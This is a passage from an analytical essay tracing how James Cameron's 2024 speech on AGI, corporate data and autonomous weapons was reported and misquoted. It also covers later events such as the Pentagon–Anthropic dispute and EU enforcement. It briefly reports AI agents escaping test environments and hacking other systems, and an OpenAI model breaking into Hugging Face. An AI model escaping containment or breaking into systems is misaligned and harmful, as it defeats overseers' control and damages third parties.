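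Cameron's contrast between companies and accountable governments looks weakest in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep untrustworthy suppliers out of military systems. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

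The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Cameron feared an AI that followed a corporation's rules, but Anthropic's rules would have forbidden two of the things he warned about. A federal court in California had found in August that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

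Anthropic is still not a dependable safeguard, because its managers could change their minds and a government it refuses can ask another company. But the case shows that a state can put heavy pressure on a leading AI company, and may do so to loosen limits on surveillance.

The European Union uses its power over the companies for nearly the opposite purpose. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). In December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI after both disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked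 other systems.

Cameron's complaint that nobody voted for AGI applies less fully to Europeans, who didn't vote on whether anyone should build these models but did elect the parliament that passed the AI Act. The Act also bans some of the tools that digital totalitarianism would need, such as scoring people on their social behaviour and then treating them badly in unrelated parts of life. However, it exempts AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it restrains companies more than it restrains the agencies that would be best placed to turn company data against the public.

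Cameron called his scenario scarier than *The Terminator* "if for no other reason than it's no longer science fiction". He was comparing how real the dangers were, not how deadly, since a digital dictatorship might leave nearly everyone alive. He added, "It's happening," which in October 2024 was true of the data collection and the race between companies, but not of the AGI or the totalitarian rule.

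*The Father of the Terminator Speaks Out* suggests another reason, which may be Poole's rather than Cameron's: Skynet's intentions were at least clear, whereas corporate control could be introduced as a convenience. People know when a missile has landed, but they may not know when a company, or a government that has obtained its records, starts using those records for something new. In the Character.AI case, the bankruptcy court required public notice of the sale, and the attorneys general could object eight days before the auction. They would get no such notice of a secret agreement between a company and an intelligence agency.

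## How the speech was reported and quoted later

The speech attracted little attention in its first week. Poole summarized it in *The Father of the Terminator Speaks Out*, and a couple of film and animation sites shared the video. Under its link, Widescreen Review ran a few lines by another writer instead of quoting Cameron. They asked who will own the robots that replace human workers and how everyone else will earn a living, and were followed by a plug for the writer's book on the subject.

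SCSP didn't do much to promote the speech either. Cameron was afraid of what armies would do with robots, but Kukura left him out of the ten-point memo on the summit and suggested using military suppliers as a first market for robots, so that makers could grow large enough to sell to everyone else.

### Business Insider's version

Most later accounts take their quotations from a Business Insider article by Lauren Edmonds. A copy was online by 15 November 2024, within about three weeks of the summit. No other major outlet seems to have reported the speech independently at the time, and no defence publication seems to have covered it at all, even though Cameron warned about armed machines.

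Edmonds led *James Cameron says the reality of AGI is 'scarier' than the fiction* with AGI in the hands of private corporations. The article includes nearly all the famous lines, including the fox guarding the hen house, the comparison with *The Terminator*, and AGI as "a mirror of us". But it leaves out the drones in Ukraine, the machines with "kill authority", the ten minutes and Asimov's laws. A reader would learn that Cameron expected AGI to come from a tech giant, but not that he spent much of the speech on weapons.

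That was a reasonable choice for a business publication, because Cameron's attack on the tech giants was newer than the subject of killer robots, which he had already covered in *The Terminator*.

The article mentions keeping humans in the loop, but Edmonds clearly attributes that remark to a Netflix series in which Cameron talked to Bill Gates. Cameron told Gates that people were putting more and more faith in machines "without humans in the loop", and then asked what would replace their sense of purpose and meaning. Anyone skimming the article might mistake this for his argument about weapons, but he was talking about what people would do with their lives.

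### Copies and rewrites

Rewriters soon altered the quotations. Edmonds reported that surveillance capitalism can "toggle pretty quickly" into digital totalitarianism, quoting only those three words of the sentence. In a rewrite for the Indian site LAFFAZ Media, Hadia Seema turned this into a full quotation, "It can toggle pretty quickly into digital totalitarianism," and moved it to just after Cameron's description of an entity that knows everyone's whereabouts. "It" now seems to mean the AGI, whereas Edmonds was describing surveillance capitalism.

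Cameron probably used the phrase "digital totalitarianism", although Edmonds's quotation marks close before it. Poole's summary also has the phrase, and he can't have been working only from Edmonds's Business Insider article, because he covers so much that it left out.

By early 2025, some readers were seeing the quotations with no mention of the speech. Calfkicker's *James Cameron says Artificial Intelligence will be a lot worse than Terminator*, on a site that mostly covers combat sports, attributes them to "recent comments" and doesn't mention a summit. The writer concludes that the dangers of AGI will emerge "not from military systems but from corporate boardrooms". Edmonds only left out the weapons argument, but this conclusion makes Cameron seem close to denying it.

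The Italian account on beppegrillo.it, the website of the comedian and politician Beppe Grillo, covers Cameron's remarks on weapons but omits those on tech companies and their data. It also includes quotations that match no other report. In one, Cameron warns that autonomous weapons could lead to conflicts on a devastating scale. In another, he credits AI with diagnosing diseases with 95% accuracy and cutting the cost of drug research by 40%.

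These quotations are unconfirmed, and the one with the percentages is especially doubtful. Nobody else recalls Cameron citing statistics, but the Italian writer often does, such as the claim that more than 90 countries invested in automated defence systems in 2024. The writer may have added some of these figures to a loose paraphrase and presented it as a quotation. Even an accurate quotation in Italian would be a translation, so it would be misleading to translate it back into English and present it as Cameron's words.

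### Kendal's column

Donald Kendal's column for Blaze Media is the most substantial response to the speech. Kendal directs the Emerging Issues Center at the Heartland Institute, a US free-market think tank. The column probably dates from 2025, because it discusses DeepSeek, a Chinese AI model that became widely known that January.

Kendal quotes the passage about a world that people "didn't vote for", but the quoted wording differs from Business Insider's.

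| Edmonds | Blaze Media |
|---|---|
| "that you are co-inhabiting with" | "and are forced to share with" |
| "a super-intelligent alien species" | "a superintelligent entity" |
| "answers to the goals and rules of a corporation" | "follows the goals of a corporation" |
| "the comms" | "your communications" |

Cameron can't have used both wordings in the same sentence. Edmonds's is more likely to be Cameron's own because it is clumsier. People say "co-inhabiting" and "comms" aloud, and an editor might tidy them up, but it is hard to see why anyone would change "your communications" to "the comms". Other sites agree with Edmonds, but they were copying, so their agreement isn't further evidence.

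Kendal seems to credit Cameron with some words that Cameron didn't use. Most of the changes are harmless, but "forced" suggests coercion, which suits a column about liberty, and without the "alien species" the AGI sounds more like a very powerful database. Kendal also prints Cameron's line about the fox and the hen house almost word for word without quotation marks, as if it were his own.

Kendal evidently drew on more than Business Insider, because he quotes Cameron asking "But whose morality?" and listing Christians, Muslims, Buddhists, Democrats and Republicans. He agrees with Cameron about the tech companies but thinks Cameron's remedy "falls short". He argues that guardrails can't rest on "subjective morality or the whims of a ruling class". He wants industry standards that build constitutional protections into AI systems, putting individual freedom, free expression and privacy ahead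 of corporate or political interests.

Kendal criticizes Cameron for suggesting guardrails "aligned with the betterment of humanity" and proposing Asimov's laws as a starting point, but SCSP's and Poole's accounts describe him as sceptical of both. Kendal probably mistook an idea Cameron was questioning for one he was recommending. When Cameron asked whose morality an AGI would follow, he was making much the same complaint as Kendal.

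Kendal's proposal still deserves consideration. People with different religions can live under one constitution because it settles how they will make joint decisions and what nobody may do to them, and leaves most other moral questions open. A constitution also has a better claim to public consent than a company's code of ethics, which partly addresses Cameron's complaint that nobody voted for AGI.

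Constitutional principles are less objective than Kendal suggests. Germany bans displays of Nazi symbols that the US Constitution protects, so somebody would have to decide whose constitution an AI should follow. The US Constitution also mainly restrains the government, so applying its protections to a company's AI would take new laws, or the voluntary standards that Kendal seems to prefer. If the companies write those standards, they will still be policing themselves.

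The proposal doesn't help much with weapons either. A right to free expression does little for a foreigner an American drone has selected as a target. Kendal doesn't discuss this problem and writes that the real threat "isn't humanoid robots with guns".

### The charge of inconsistency

Critics accused Cameron of inconsistency before the speech. On the day he joined Stability AI's board, Tangermann, in *James Cameron, Who Warned of Skynet, Joins Board of AI Company*, asked what could possibly go wrong, a stock phrase that Cameron used about AGI a month later. Two days after the appointment, Pernalete (2024), in *How James Cameron Went From Warning Us About AI to Joining Skynet*, wrote that he was joining an arms race whose ultimate goal was "a Skynet-like superintelligence". This exaggerates the role of a company best known for generating images. Pernalete also acknowledged that Cameron had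 objected specifically to the weaponization of AI.

The charge reached a bigger audience in April 2025, after Cameron appeared on Meta's podcast *Boz to the Future*. Fox News' *FoxNews AI Newsletter* (2025) said on 19 April that he "flip-flops on AI". Kotaku called him a "former staunch AI detractor" and attributed his change of view to the cost of visual effects.

Cameron said on the podcast that the cost of effects-heavy films had to fall by half. He said AI could achieve this without studios laying off half their staff, by helping artists finish shots twice as fast.

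The Fox News article under the "flip-flops" headline claims that Cameron "denounced the use of AI in 2023", but it quotes only his remarks from that year about AI in weapons and AI as a screenwriter. Someone can fear a computer that runs a battle and still want one to trace an actor's outline frame by frame. The article doesn't mention the 2024 speech, which contradicts the headline. Cameron was already on Stability AI's board when he welcomed AI and warned against AGI at the summit, so he held both views at once. He still held both in August 2025, when he told Rolling Stone that he was learning to use generative AI for his films and was worried about what could happen with a military, The A.V. Club reported.

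On the podcast, Cameron said he had joined the board "to understand the space, to understand what's on the minds of the developers". In the same answer, he said he wanted to fit the technology into the production of visual effects. His defenders can fairly quote the first remark, but it doesn't make him a watchdog, since he joined partly to use the developers' technology.

The critics missed some better evidence in the podcast, whose host, Andrew Bosworth, was Meta's chief technology officer. According to Meta's *Boz to the Future Episode 23*, Cameron's company Lightstorm Vision had recently signed a partnership to produce 3D entertainment for Meta's headsets. About six months after warning of tech giants with everybody's data and an AGI, Cameron was in business with a company that makes most of its money from advertising targeted with personal data and is trying to build very advanced AI.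 He now had a financial interest in one of the companies he had warned about, though making 3D films for a headset doesn't bring AGI any closer, and he may have been sincere as both a critic and a partner.

Cameron also argued on the podcast that copyright law should judge AI by what it produces rather than by what it learned from, much as a court would judge a screenwriter who had watched *Star Wars*. Applied to personal data, the same principle would let a company train its AI on everyone's messages as long as the AI didn't repeat them, which is hard to reconcile with his fear of an AGI that knows what everyone believes.

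According to Den of Geek's *Only Self-Policing Will Prevent AI From Becoming Skynet*, Cameron said in another podcast after the speech that the film industry needed to be "self-policing" about generative AI, and he called government regulation "a blunt instrument". At the summit he had mocked the idea of tech companies judging what is good for humanity. He could consistently want outside control only for companies building AGI, since they can do much more damage than film studios. But he would need to explain why studios can police themselves if AI companies can't, when both have money at stake.

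### The 2026 clip and "Skynet Day"

On 10 June 2026, about 20 months after the summit, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) posted a short video of the part of the speech that Business Insider had left out, in which Cameron discussed AGI and weapons. The caption mentioned "a question nobody in AI wants to answer". A later capture of the page shows 1,316 views and six comments. SCSP's work on national security is enough to explain why it chose this passage, without assuming that it wanted to spare the tech giants.

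Six weeks later, the speech reached a much larger audience after an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI announced the break-in on Tuesday 21 July and called it an "unprecedented cyber incident", according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *For some, so-called 'Skynet Day' came too close to sci-fi* (2026). People began to call the next day, 22 July, "Skynet Day". Logan Graham, who leads the team at Anthropic that tests its models for dangerous abilities, told colleagues to remember the moment as "the first true AI safety incident". Some researchers felt the break-in had vindicated their warnings about a threat to humanity, while other people saw it mainly as a reason to build better defences.

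The Associated Press published Kellman and Bahr's (2026) article, *For some, so-called 'Skynet Day' came too close to sci-fi*, on 26 July. Fortune ran it under a headline about Cameron trying to warn us, and other outlets used the original headline. Kellman and Bahr write that the Skynet of the films "is not at hand". They end by quoting Cameron from "a 2024 video": "The Skynet problem," he said, "is an actual thing."

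Kellman and Bahr don't name the summit or SCSP, but they link to the YouTube video that Widescreen Review identified in October 2024 as Cameron's message to the summit. The sentence they quote isn't in Business Insider's article or any of the rewrites, so they probably took it directly from the recording.

Kellman and Bahr quoted so little of the speech that readers can't tell whether "the Skynet problem" meant a machine that turns on its makers or an army that takes people out of the decision to kill. Readers of an article about a runaway AI model would naturally assume Cameron meant the machine, but in most accounts of the speech he worried more about the people and companies an AGI would serve. For his views on AI weapons, Kellman and Bahr used his 2023 interview with CTV, although the video they linked to has a long passage on the subject.
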